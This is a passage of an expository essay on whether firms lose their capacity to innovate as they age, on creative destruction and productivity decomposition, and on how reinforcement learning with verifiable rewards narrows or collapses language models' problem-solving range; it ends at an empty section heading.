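Loderer, Stulz and Waelchli (2017), in *Firm Rigidities and the Decline in Growth Opportunities*, found that as listed companies get older, their Tobin's Q falls and they invest less. Q would fall somewhat even if a company lost none of its abilities. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and a market value of $300 million, because investors expect a planned factory to be worth $200 million more than it costs. Its Q, the ratio of market value to assets, is 3. It then raises $200 million and builds the factory, which is worth $400 million. It now has assets of $300 million and a market value of $500 million, so its Q is about 1.7. The plan succeeded completely, but to bring Q back to 3 the company would need new opportunities worth $400 million, twice as much as before.

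Loderer and his co-authors argue that companies fail to replace their opportunities because they organize themselves to run existing assets efficiently, which requires more formal and less flexible procedures. This resembles the productivity dilemma at Ford. Organizing this way is also reasonable, since a company with a valuable factory should run it well.

They tested the theory using state laws that made companies harder to take over. If investors' pressure for efficiency makes firms rigid, Q should fall more slowly where managers have less reason to fear a takeover. Q did fall more slowly for companies in states that adopted such laws than for companies elsewhere. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with age, because the laws changed the pressure on companies without changing their age. The result shows that protected companies' market value held up better relative to their assets,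 but not that the companies were better run.

### Do older companies disappear more often?

If firms decay internally as they age, old firms should fail at a higher rate each year than young ones. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined records of more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009 and found that a company's chance of disappearing hardly depended on how long it had been listed.

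If companies die at a constant rate λ, the share that survives for t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>, and half of those remaining disappear every 0.693/λ years. Daepp and colleagues estimated this half-life at around ten years. When they left out companies that were still operating at the end of the study period, the estimate fell to about seven, because those companies included many of the longest-lived.

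The table compares 1,000 companies that face a constant death rate of 7 percent a year with 1,000 whose rate starts at 2 percent and rises by one percentage point each year.

| Years since listing | Survivors at a constant rate | Survivors at a rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 497 | 497 |
| 20 | 247 | 91 |
| 30 | 122 | 6 |

The two groups look the same after ten years, but the second has almost disappeared after 30. Real companies resemble the first group. If anything, Daepp and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that more companies survive to old age than would at a constant death rate.

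Even if the death rate for all companies together stays constant, each company could still be decaying. Suppose half of all companies start with a death rate of 15 percent a year and half with 3 percent, so the average is 9 percent. If no company's rate changes, the weaker companies die off faster, and after ten years the average among survivors is about 5.8 percent. For the average to stay at 9 percent, the survivors' own rates would have to rise. Decay could offset the loss of weak companies, but it would have to do so almost exactly, for decades and in many industries. A simpler explanation is that any decay is usually too weak or too uneven to affect survival much.

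A company's disappearance from the records does not necessarily mean that it failed. Mergers account for 45 percent of disappearances, while bankruptcy and liquidation together account for only 8 percent. A buyer may want a company because it is failing and cheap, or because it has something valuable, as Conner did when Seagate bought it. Daepp and colleagues found a roughly constant rate for mergers and for other disappearances separately, so mergers alone do not explain the constant overall rate. But the other disappearances are not a reliable measure of failure either, because they include many companies that left the stock market or stopped reporting for unspecified reasons.

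The study also counts a company's age from the first year its sales appear in the database, not from its founding. Many companies are decades old when they first list their shares, so the data omit any earlier decline or recovery. Disappearance is also a crude measure, because a company can stop improving and still survive for years by selling an established product.

Records that follow firms from their founding show that they become less likely to close as they age. *Firm age and performance* (Coad, Holm and colleagues, 2018) describes research by Michael Anyadike-Danes and Mark Hart on 239,000 British firms founded in 1998. Two-thirds closed within five years, and only 10 percent reached age 15. This means about 20 percent of the remaining firms closed each year for the first five years, and about 11 percent each year afterward. The survivors' average growth was nearly flat after age five,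 so most had stopped growing while still young. Melolinna and Schneider, on the Bank of England's staff blog, also found that British firms were on average less likely to close as they got older.

### Size, survival and founding dates

Older firms can appear stronger or weaker depending on whether researchers control for size. The invented figures below show 100 young firms and 100 old ones.

| | Young firms | Share closing in a year | Old firms | Share closing in a year |
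|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90 | 10% | 20 | 12% |
| Large | 10 | 2% | 80 | 3% |
| All | 100 | 9.2% | 100 | 4.8% |

Old firms close more often than young firms of the same size, but less often overall, because more of them are large and large firms close less often. Coad argues that the overall comparison is the right way to measure the total effect of age, since firms need time to grow and size is one of the benefits of getting older. He is skeptical of a study that controlled for size and estimated that the age-related risk of closing was 15 times higher for a 100-year-old firm than for a one-year-old firm.

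Comparing firms within a size group removes the protection that size provides, but it is an imperfect test of internal decay because the old and young firms differ in more than age. A small old firm has often tried to grow and failed, while a small young firm may be about to grow quickly. Sørensen and Stuart also controlled for size, so their results have a milder version of this problem.

Average productivity can also rise without any firm improving, because the least productive firms close and drop out of the average. This would tend to hide decline in the firms that survive. In patent studies, firms that stop patenting altogether may drop out of the data too.

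Age is also hard to separate from history. A firm that was 40 years old in 2000 was founded in 1960, and any two of these facts determine the third. If such firms did badly in 2000, the cause could be their age, conditions when they were founded, or conditions in 2000. Statistical methods can separate the three only with additional assumptions. Mehta, Rysman and Simcoe (2008) discuss the same difficulty with the age of patents in *Identifying the Age Profile of Patent Citations*. The difficulty matters in practice, since Melolinna and Schneider found that British firms founded after the financial crisis were more resilient than older ones.

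*Invention and the Life Course* reports that as inventors age, their patents receive fewer citations and become less disruptive, on average. If old firms employ older inventors, some of the apparent effect of a firm's age may come from the age of its staff, and staff turnover could reduce it.

Patents also leave out much of the economy. Restaurants and shops seldom patent their improvements, and manufacturers may keep a better process secret. Firms that do patent are more likely to be large. In Akcigit and Kerr's sample, 14 percent had more than 500 employees at some point, compared with about 0.3 percent of all American firms. An old company may file more patents simply because it has a large legal department, so a rising count can overstate its inventiveness.

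### A shift toward refinement

*Age of U.S. public firms, proximity to the past patent portfolio* (2025) measured how closely American companies' new patents resembled their earlier ones. Companies that stayed closer to their past work produced more inventions of lower quality, which helped explain why quality declines as firms age. The study recommends that older firms change their research focus. But a company usually does this when it sees a promising opportunity elsewhere, so a company without one might gain less from changing focus.

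Total output does not seem to have suffered. A 2026 analysis of all patenting American firms over 45 years found that patents per unit of research input rose on average. This figure describes the whole economy and does not track how individual firms change as they age. Still, established firms employ a growing share of inventors, so the rise would be surprising if those firms were generally losing their ability to invent.

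There is less evidence on whether older firms cope worse with sudden change, though Coad and colleagues describe two studies that suggest they do. Older British firms suffered more in the 2008 financial crisis, and foreign sales fell less at young Italian exporters than at established ones when the currency rose. But the same review finds mixed results on whether young firms are more innovative, and one study it cites suggests they may be more inclined to favor short-term results. Coad also finds no fixed age at which performance starts to fall. Nokia began as a wood pulp mill in 1865 and moved into rubber and then telecommunications.

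The best-supported finding is that as firms get older and larger, more of their research refines what they already do. The evidence that they invent less is much weaker, and in the two industries Sørensen and Stuart studied, firms invented more as they aged. This narrowing may even be profitable, since investors highly value a firm's citations of its own earlier patents. It matters more for technical progress if no other firms explore what the established ones neglect.

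## Progress through the replacement of firms in American industry

If established firms mostly refine what they already do, the economy can still progress as long as other firms try what they neglect. In the extreme case, no firm improves after its founding, and all progress comes from better firms replacing worse ones. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter popularized the term creative destruction for growth in which new firms and products displace old ones. He called it "the essential fact about capitalism" (quoted in The Hill's *Nobel economics prize goes to 3 researchers for explaining innovation-driven economic growth*). But he also argued in the book that large companies had taken over much of the work of innovation, so he didn't think all progress came from replacing firms.

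### How the prospect of displacement pays for research

In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a mathematical model of creative destruction, for which they received half of the 2025 Nobel economics prize (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025). In the model, one firm sells the best version of a product and profits from it until someone else invents a better one and takes over the market. Each invention builds on the one before, so quality keeps rising.

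In the basic version, the leading firm does no research because of the replacement effect. Each firm therefore improves the product only once, yet the economy grows indefinitely.

Leading the market is worth roughly V = π/(r + d), where π is the leader's yearly profit, r is the interest rate and d is the yearly chance that a rival displaces the leader. Suppose the leader earns $10 million a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. Suppose also that each outside research team costs $0.5 million a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of inventing a better product.

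| Research teams | Leader's yearly chance of displacement | Value of leading | Expected yearly gain per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | $100 million | $1 million |
| 15 | 15% | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| 25 | 25% | $33 million | $0.33 million |

With five teams, research earns twice what it costs, so more teams start work. With 25, it loses money and some give up. The number settles at 15, where the expected gain just covers the cost. Teams do research because they hope to displace the leader, but the risk that they will later be displaced themselves limits how much research is worth doing. If each invention improves the product by 10 percent, quality rises by about 1.4 percent a year, and the average leader stays ahead for just under seven years.

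Leading firms have a reason to obstruct this process, and Nobel Prize Outreach's *Philippe Aghion* (2025) notes that such conflicts can block innovation if a society manages them badly. Suppose the leader lobbies for rules that double the cost of a research team to $1 million. The number of teams falls to five, growth falls to about 0.5 percent a year, and the average leader keeps its position for 20 years. Leading the market is then worth twice as much, so the leader, like the interest groups in Olson's theory, gains from slower progress.

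Later versions of the model let established firms innovate too. *From Creative Destruction to the Inverted-U* (Chen, 2025) traces how this work led to the idea that innovation is highest at a moderate level of competition. A firm that is level with its rivals may innovate to escape them, but one that has fallen behind may see little profit in catching up if competition is fierce.

### Dividing up productivity growth

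To find out how much replacement matters in practice, economists divide an industry's productivity growth into parts. Productivity is output per unit of input, such as an hour of work. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan set out a widely used formula in their work on American manufacturing plants:

P<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>0</sub> = Σ<sub>C</sub> s<sub>0</sub>Δp + Σ<sub>C</sub> (p<sub>0</sub> − P<sub>0</sub>)Δs + Σ<sub>C</sub> ΔpΔs + Σ<sub>N</sub> s<sub>1</sub>(p<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>0</sub>) − Σ<sub>X</sub> s<sub>0</sub>(p<sub>0</sub> − P<sub>0</sub>)

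P is the industry's average productivity, p is one firm's productivity, and s is the firm's share of the industry. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the period, and Δ is the change between them. C stands for continuing firms, N for new firms, and X for exiting firms.

Consider an industry where firm A stays open, firm B closes and firm C enters.

| Firm | Share at start | Productivity at start | Share at end | Productivity at end |
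|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 110 | 60% | 120 |
| B | 50% | 90 | – | – |
| C | – | – | 40% | 130 |

Average productivity rises from 100 to 124. The five terms of the formula divide this gain of 24 points as follows.

| Source of growth | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A becomes more productive | 0.5 × 10 | 5 |
| A, already above average, gains market share | 10 × 0.1 | 1 |
| A gains share while improving | 10 × 0.1 | 1 |
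| C enters with above-average productivity | 0.4 × 30 | 12 |
| B exits with below-average productivity | −0.5 × (−10) | 5 |

Entry and exit together contribute 17 of the 24 points, or 71 percent. The split depends partly on the choice of formula. A second formula compares each firm with the average of the industry's starting and final productivity, which is 112 here. Under that formula, C's entry contributes 7.2 points and B's exit contributes 11. Foster and her co-authors prefer the first formula, but they point out that the second is less sensitive to errors in the data.

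The length of the period matters even more. In the manufacturing studies that Foster and colleagues compared, plants that had opened within the past year employed only 1 percent of American manufacturing workers, while those that had opened within the past ten years employed 26 percent. The average productivity of entrants also rises as they learn and as the weakest close. Entry will therefore tend to account for much more of the measured productivity growth in a study covering ten years than in a study covering one.

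The state of the economy can also affect how much productivity growth comes from improvement within plants. Between 1977 and 1982, a period that ended in a severe slump, American plants that stayed open became less productive on the whole, so the industry's modest productivity gains came from shifts between plants. In the recovery that followed, improvement within plants contributed a great deal.

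### Retailing in the 1990s

The strongest evidence for progress through replacement comes from American shops. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2006) found that virtually all of the growth in retail labor productivity in the 1990s came from new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed. The shops that stayed open contributed almost nothing overall. Retailers were adopting new technology at the time, such as computerized inventory control, and many of the gains seem to have required opening a new shop.

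But *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that much of the movement of business between shops took place within firms. When a chain closes a cramped old shop and opens a large new one, the calculation records an exit and an entry, even though the same company has improved its own operations.

This can reverse the result. Suppose B and C in the example were the old and new shops of one chain, with the same sales and productivity as before. The chain would have raised its productivity from 90 to 130. Improvement within firms would then account for 25 points, slightly more than the whole gain of 24, and shifts in market share would account for −1.

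### Established firms that improve their own products

In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) studied firms instead of individual workplaces and concluded that incumbents, which they define as firms at least five years old, produce more growth than younger entrants do. Their data cover nearly all private American businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013.

Government records do not show which firm improved which product, so Garcia-Macia and his co-authors inferred it from employment. A firm that takes over a rival's product gains all of that product's customers at once, so it should hire many people while the rival lays many off. A firm that improves its own product should grow more gradually. The economists simulated an economy with both kinds of innovation and entirely new products, and searched for the mix that best matched the actual pattern of hiring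 and layoffs.

Creative destruction alone fit the data badly. It produced too few small changes in employment, whereas in 2003–2013 firms that less than tripled in size over five years created about 36 percent of the jobs added by growing firms. It also implied that large firms should almost never close, because rivals would have to take over all their products at once. In fact, about 6 percent of large firms and about 8 percent of small ones closed each year.

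The working paper by Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016) gives the detailed estimates.

| Source of productivity growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents improving their own products | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| Incumbents taking over others' products | 8% | 14% | 7% |
| Entrants taking over existing products | 19% | 14% | 16% |
| Entrants creating new products | 13% | 9% | 5% |
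| Total productivity growth per year | 1.66% | 2.30% | 1.32% |

The contrast with the retail study is smaller than it first appears, because this sample includes retailers and the model treats a new Walmart store like a new product of an existing firm. New workplaces also account for much of the job creation in these data. When the economists left out workplaces that had opened or closed within a five-year period, the rate of job creation in 2003–2013 fell from 32.5 to about 10 percent.

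Using employment to measure innovation is a more serious problem. A firm may double its productivity without hiring many people, because regulations or the cost of expanding hold it back. When the economists adjusted their estimates with productivity data from manufacturing, creative destruction's estimated share of growth in 2003–2013 rose from 23 to 49 percent, and the share from incumbents' improvements to their own products fell to 41 percent. Measuring changes in employment over one year instead of five lowered the original estimate for creative destruction from 23 to 11 percent.

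The share of growth from creative destruction also varies with the pace of technological change. In information and communication technology, productivity grew by 12 percent a year in 1983–1993, 26 percent in 1993–2003 and 10 percent in 2003–2013. Over the same three periods, the estimated share from creative destruction rose from 17 to 36 percent, then fell to 15 percent. The model fits such abrupt changes poorly, but the pattern is consistent with replacement mattering most when a technology changes fast, as it did for disk drive makers.

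### What this implies for the decay of firms

If firms generally lost the ability to improve as they aged, incumbents could hardly produce most of the economy's growth, so the result counts against the strong claim that progress depends on replacement alone. Six-year-old firms count as incumbents, but much older firms also contributed a large share of the growth. In the estimates based on one-year changes, firms more than 15 years old contributed 51 percent of productivity growth in 2003–2013, and firms in their first year contributed 9 percent.

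The weaker claim that firms improve more slowly as they age could still be true. Old firms employ most American workers, so they could account for half of all growth while improving more slowly than young ones. The model cannot test this claim, because it assumes that every product has the same chance of being improved by its current owner, whether that firm is six years old or 60.

The model also assumes that an improvement is equally large on average whether a firm makes it to its own product or to a rival's. In Jo and Kim's (2026) model, one act of creative destruction raises quality more than one improvement by the product's owner. If that is right, treating the two as equal understates replacement's contribution. Other firms may also learn more from young firms' inventions than from those of old firms, an effect that Garcia-Macia and his co-authors acknowledge their estimates leave out.

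### Whether firms evolve

Competition removes weak firms and lets strong ones grow, so it is tempting to call the replacement of firms a kind of evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, rejected the comparison in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). His argument uses Price's equation, a formula from evolutionary biology:

change in the average of a trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

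A firm's fitness here means the number of new firms it gives rise to. Suppose half of all firms train their staff well. Each of these gives rise to 1.2 new firms on average, while each of the others gives rise to 0.8. The covariance between training well and fitness is 0.1, so if new firms copy their parents exactly, the share that train well rises from 50 to 60 percent in one generation. But if new firms choose their methods without regard to their parents, the share stays at 50 percent.

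Yudkowsky argues that real firms are closer to the second case. Much of a corporation's character comes from its leaders, who cannot be copied when it creates a subsidiary. If each generation kept half of its parent's advantage, only about 6 percent would remain after four generations. DNA, by contrast, is copied with roughly one error per 100 million letters, so a gene that gives a 3 percent advantage can last the 768 generations it needs to spread.

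Bankruptcy still removes incompetent firms, but Yudkowsky compares this to the loss of stars that exploded early, which does not make future stars last longer. In his view, people design the complex features of a successful company, and competition adds only a little information about which designs work.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, agrees that firms vary and face selection but do not replicate. If they did, Gwern argues, the descendants of one outstanding company would have taken over most industries by now. Gwern still considers bankruptcy important as a slow outer check on the faster learning inside a firm.

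A firm makes millions of decisions before it succeeds or fails, and bankruptcy does not show which of them were wrong. Managers therefore rely on quicker measures, such as a website's daily users. These let them learn much faster but can mislead them, for example if the extra users never pay for anything. A firm that keeps following a misleading measure eventually runs out of money and closes, which ends the error. This can take decades, as it did with the retailer Sears, but a firm cannot avoid it by scoring well on its own measures.

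Gwern compares this with a system that DeepMind built in 2018 to play a team video game. Thirty AI agents learned quickly from points they scored during each match, while a slower process replaced agents that lost too often with altered copies of better ones. The agents had an advantage over firms because they could be copied exactly.

Some readers who replied to Yudkowsky's essay suggested that he had chosen the wrong unit of selection. A successful idea can spread from one firm to another without any firm reproducing, and firms also pass on staff, documents and software. One reader cited Eric Beinhocker's *The Origin of Wealth*, in which the unit of selection is the business plan. Others doubted that firms copy ideas well enough. American manufacturers, for instance, took decades to adopt statistical quality control, and many never did. Yudkowsky observes in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But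 Work Anyway)* that markets can spread success faster than genes do, because investors fund a profitable business and competitors imitate it.

Models of growth depend on this kind of inheritance. Aghion and Howitt assume that each inventor starts from the best existing product, and Garcia-Macia and his co-authors assume something similar. This is reasonable where a rival can buy a product, take it apart and hire some of the people who made it. If all of a firm's knowledge disappeared when it closed, replacement could still raise average productivity by removing the worst firms, but the gains would shrink once few bad firms remained. An economy can therefore keep improving as new firms replace old ones, even if firms themselves do not evolve, provided the new firms can learn from the old.

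### Fewer new firms

The replacement of firms appears to have slowed in the United States. The Congressional Research Service reports in *Is U.S. Entrepreneurship Declining?* (2024) that researchers broadly agree entrepreneurship has declined over several decades. In data from Garcia-Macia and his co-authors, the share of workers at firms less than five years old fell from 23.5 percent in 1983–1993 to 15.5 percent in 2003–2013.

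Business formation has since picked up. Newman and Fikri, of the Economic Innovation Group, report that new firms made up 8.9 percent of all firms in 2021, the highest share since the recession of 2007–2009. There were nearly 5 percent more new firms than before the pandemic. Applications to start businesses grew much more, though many applicants never open one. Fikri and Newman found that applications from businesses likely to hire were 37 percent higher in 2023 than in 2019.

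The recovery has not reversed the long decline. The U.S. Census Bureau (2025) has released annual figures through 2023. Poleg's *Data Dashboard*, which tracks the Census series, shows that new workplaces remain a smaller share of the total than in the late 1970s. These figures count locations, so they include new branches of old companies. Not every new firm is a potential rival to an established one, either. The Kauffman Foundation's *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (2026), which covers 1996 to 2025, separates people who start businesses because they see an opportunity from those who start them out of necessity.

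Slower entry has probably reduced growth somewhat. By the estimates in the table above, entrants added about 0.54 percentage points to annual productivity growth in 1983–1993 and 0.27 in 2003–2013. That fall accounts for almost four-fifths of the slowdown between the two periods, while incumbents' contribution hardly changed. However, the model's estimate of the number of new products depends largely on growth in total employment, which also slowed. Slower employment growth caused by an aging population could therefore appear in the estimates as a decline in innovation.

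Entry and growth can also move in opposite directions. Between 1983–1993 and 1993–2003, the share of workers at young firms fell by about five percentage points, yet productivity growth rose from 1.66 to 2.30 percent a year, mainly because incumbents improved their own products faster. It is uncertain whether incumbents would keep doing so if few challengers remained. Some firms improve because they fear displacement, and others might invest more if they expected to keep their market longer. The estimates treat each kind of innovation separately, so they cannot show which response is stronger.

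A fall in the number of new firms may harm variety more than total output, because it leaves more of the exploration to incumbents, which do the least of it. In the main estimates, incumbents created no entirely new products in any of the three decades. In an alternative version that fitted the data better, they created about four for every 100 existing products every five years, and these were of less than half the average quality. Both figures are indirect, but they fit the patent evidence that older and larger firms concentrate on refining what they have.

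## Language models trained on their own successful answers

Language models also learn from their own successes when developers train them by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward. This training improves a model's typical answers, but researchers disagree about whether it also reduces the range of problems the model can solve. In some experiments, continued training has made a model worse at the task it was being trained on.

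### How the training works

The method works best on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. It has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem, often eight or 16. Its choices are partly random, so the answers differ.
2. A program checks each answer, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
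3. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

A common training rule called GRPO compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. It adjusts the model in proportion to

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all get 0. The model therefore learns nothing from the problems it finds hardest, as Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026).

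### How success narrows a model's choices

Suppose a model has three strategies, A, B and C, which solve 60, 40 and 20 percent of ordinary problems. C always solves a few rare problems that A and B never solve. The model starts by using A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent. In this simplified version of training, each round multiplies each strategy's share of use by its success rate on ordinary problems, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent.

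Policy entropy measures how widely the model spreads its choices. It equals −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p, where p is each strategy's share of those choices. With three strategies, it is 1.58 if the model uses them equally and 0 if it always uses the same one.

| Rounds of training | Shares of A, B and C | Policy entropy | Chance of solving an ordinary problem in one attempt | Chance of solving a rare problem within 64 attempts |
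|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.49 | 46% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 76%, 20%, 3% | 0.93 | 55% | 89% |
| 5 | 93%, 7%, 0.2% | 0.39 | 58% | 9% |

Researchers measure both effects with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a test has nine ordinary problems for every rare one, five rounds of training raise pass@1 from 43 to 53 percent but lower pass@64 from almost 100 to 91 percent.

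The narrowing also reinforces itself. At first, the chance that at least one of eight attempts at a problem uses C is 83 percent. After five rounds it is about 1 percent, so even if a rare problem that C solves comes up in training, probably none of the attempts will use C. As with the hot stove effect, the neglected option gets too few trials to reveal its value.

In practice, training can also make a model use a strategy less even when the alternative is no better, because it more often rewards the strategy the model tries more often. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) summarizes a related explanation by Cui and colleagues, who trace falling entropy to rewards for answers the model already favored.

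Lower entropy is not harmful in itself, since a model should stop using strategies that never work. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which entropy fell while performance on new problems kept improving. The fall becomes a problem when the model stops using strategies it would need later.

### The dispute over what models can solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original ("base") models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about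 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

Lucky guesses could inflate a score based on so many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-mathematics problems it solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach.

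Verma reached the same conclusion with a model of 14 billion parameters. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. But the test had only 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 is a difference of one problem, from 20 solved to 19. The trained model also solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve, which is more informative.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 29 school-mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts. The problems were fairly easy, so the result does not rule out new abilities on harder ones.

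The best evidence of narrowing comes from a number puzzle for which a program can list every solution. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave models a few numbers to combine into a target, using each number once. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 or as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9. Between steps 25 and 450 of one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 12.1 to 42.9 percent, while the share solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) fell from 63.3 to 57.0 percent. The share of all possible solutions that the model found in 320 attempts per problem fell from 47 to 27 percent.

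The model could still finish many solutions that it now rarely started. In a second run, the trained model completed a solution beginning with a particular number and operation only 1.8 percent of the time. When Zhou and Li supplied that opening, the rate rose to 21.2 percent. They also blended some of the final model's weights with those from an earlier stage of training. The blended model found 37 percent more solutions with no loss of pass@1, so part of the narrowing was reversible.

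The second run also shows that the measured effect of training depends on where the comparison starts. Pass@256 rose from 23 percent in the base model to 60 percent at step 50, then fell to 39 percent by the end. Training narrowed the model after step 50, but the final model still solved more problems than the base model, which had rarely written its answers in the required format.

A fall in pass@256 may not matter to someone who wants one good answer, especially if they cannot check 256 answers. It matters more for continued self-improvement, because the model can learn only from the successful answers it produces.

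### Problems gained and problems lost

If a model gains some abilities and loses others, a fall in pass@k can hide the gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked 976 test problems while they trained a model with 7 billion parameters. The base model solved 711 of them within 256 attempts. By the end of training, the model could no longer solve 152 of these, but it could solve 38 of the other 265. Earlier, after two passes through the training problems, it could solve 70 of the 265.

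Some of these changes were due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts may well fail all of the next 256. Of the 38 gains, 21 rested on a single correct answer. The losses are better established, because the base model had solved 91 of the 152 lost problems at least twice.

Chen and colleagues blame overtraining on problems that the model can already solve. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

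pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

for that problem. With p at one in eight, pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More practice can make the model more reliable on the problem but cannot raise pass@256, and it can narrow the model's choices elsewhere. On two harder tests, the last three-quarters of training raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

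Chen and colleagues then trained the model only on problems for which all eight of its answers were wrong. The model would learn nothing from these problems under GRPO, so they used a rule that makes each wrong answer less likely and answers the model has not tried more likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests. They also developed a method that gives such problems the most weight but keeps some that the model occasionally solves. On a competition test, it raised pass@256 from 16 to 19 of 30 problems (53.3 to 63.3 percent). On three larger tests, pass@256 rose by at most 0.4 percentage points, so there the method mainly prevented losses. They ran each method only once.

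Cai and colleagues report larger gains from a curriculum that follows the limits of what a model can solve. They used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and repeated three steps:

1. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find out which ones it could barely solve or not solve at all.
2. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and the model learned from them.
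3. The model practiced by reinforcement learning on a range of problems suited to its current ability.

After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than in the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models and three tests, the base models could not solve a problem in 538 cases. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these, but they could no longer solve 38 that the base models had solved, so 350 cases remained unsolved.

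The worked solutions came from another model, so this is not pure self-improvement. The solutions introduced outside ideas, as recruits do in March's simulation. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's answers can add new ways of reasoning.

Longer training may also help. Du and colleagues restarted a 1.5-billion-parameter model after its progress seemed to have stopped and trained it for another 2,000 steps. Its accuracy, ignoring the format of its answers, rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. The plateau was therefore not final, but this result doesn't show that the model could solve problems previously out of reach.

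In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues make that stronger claim for prolonged training. Verma notes that, besides training for longer, they use a wider variety of tasks and periodically update the reference model, an earlier version that the model is discouraged from moving too far from. Verma did not test this method and accepts that it might widen the range of problems a model can solve.

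The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the type of task. In *PRISM* (2026), it raised a conventionally trained model's pass@64 on mathematics but lowered it on programming. Starting from a model trained to give more varied answers, and adding noise during reinforcement learning, prevented most of the loss.

These results count against the claim that reinforcement learning can never add to what a model can solve. They also show that a model often loses more than it gains when ordinary training continues on familiar problems. Most of the experiments used open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so they are uncertain evidence about the largest commercial models, which have kept improving with the help of such training.

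### When performance itself collapses

A model that narrows can still get better at its usual task, but *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports on a model that lost the ability it was practicing. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs and earned a reward when they worked. Its success rate rose from 25 to 81 percent in the first 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200, even though the tasks and the reward stayed the same throughout.

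That curve comes from a single run. Lin also trained models in chains of ten rounds, each 20 steps long, and repeated the chains with different random starting conditions. In one variant, Lin stopped each round soon after the point where the previous round had peaked and carried the best version of the model forward. In another, Lin replaced the basic training rule with GRPO.

| Training method | Number of chains | Average success rate at the end |
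|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 5 | 11.8% |
| Basic rule with early stopping | 3 | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 5 | 20.7% |
| GRPO with early stopping | 3 | 17.0% |

Early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled the final success rate, but neither brought the average above the 25 percent that the untrained model scored. Of the three chains that combined them, two beat comparable chains that used GRPO alone, while the third did well for nine rounds and then fell to zero in the tenth.

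GRPO preserved more of the model's progress from one round to the next, but it did not stop performance from falling within rounds. Under both rules, performance fell by an average of about 17 percentage points from a round's best step to its last. Part of that drop is probably noise, because the best of 20 uncertain measurements will usually be higher than the last, even if ability has not changed.

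The final scores are also uncertain. Lin reports that the average success rate after five rounds with the basic rule was 12.3 percent in one comparison and 41.5 percent in a later test of final models on problems of similar difficulty. The 200-step collapse is too large for ordinary noise to explain easily, but the figures from the shorter rounds are a less reliable measure of how much ability the models lost.

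A penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model did not prevent the collapse. Restarting from a good version worked better, at least in single runs. A model restarted from step 50 rose from 63 to 81 percent over 20 more steps, while one restarted from step 150 fell from 41 percent to zero. Lin suspects that training narrowed the model around patterns that had earned rewards, but the main experiments tracked only the success rate, so they do not establish that a loss of variety caused the collapse.

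### Keeping other answers available

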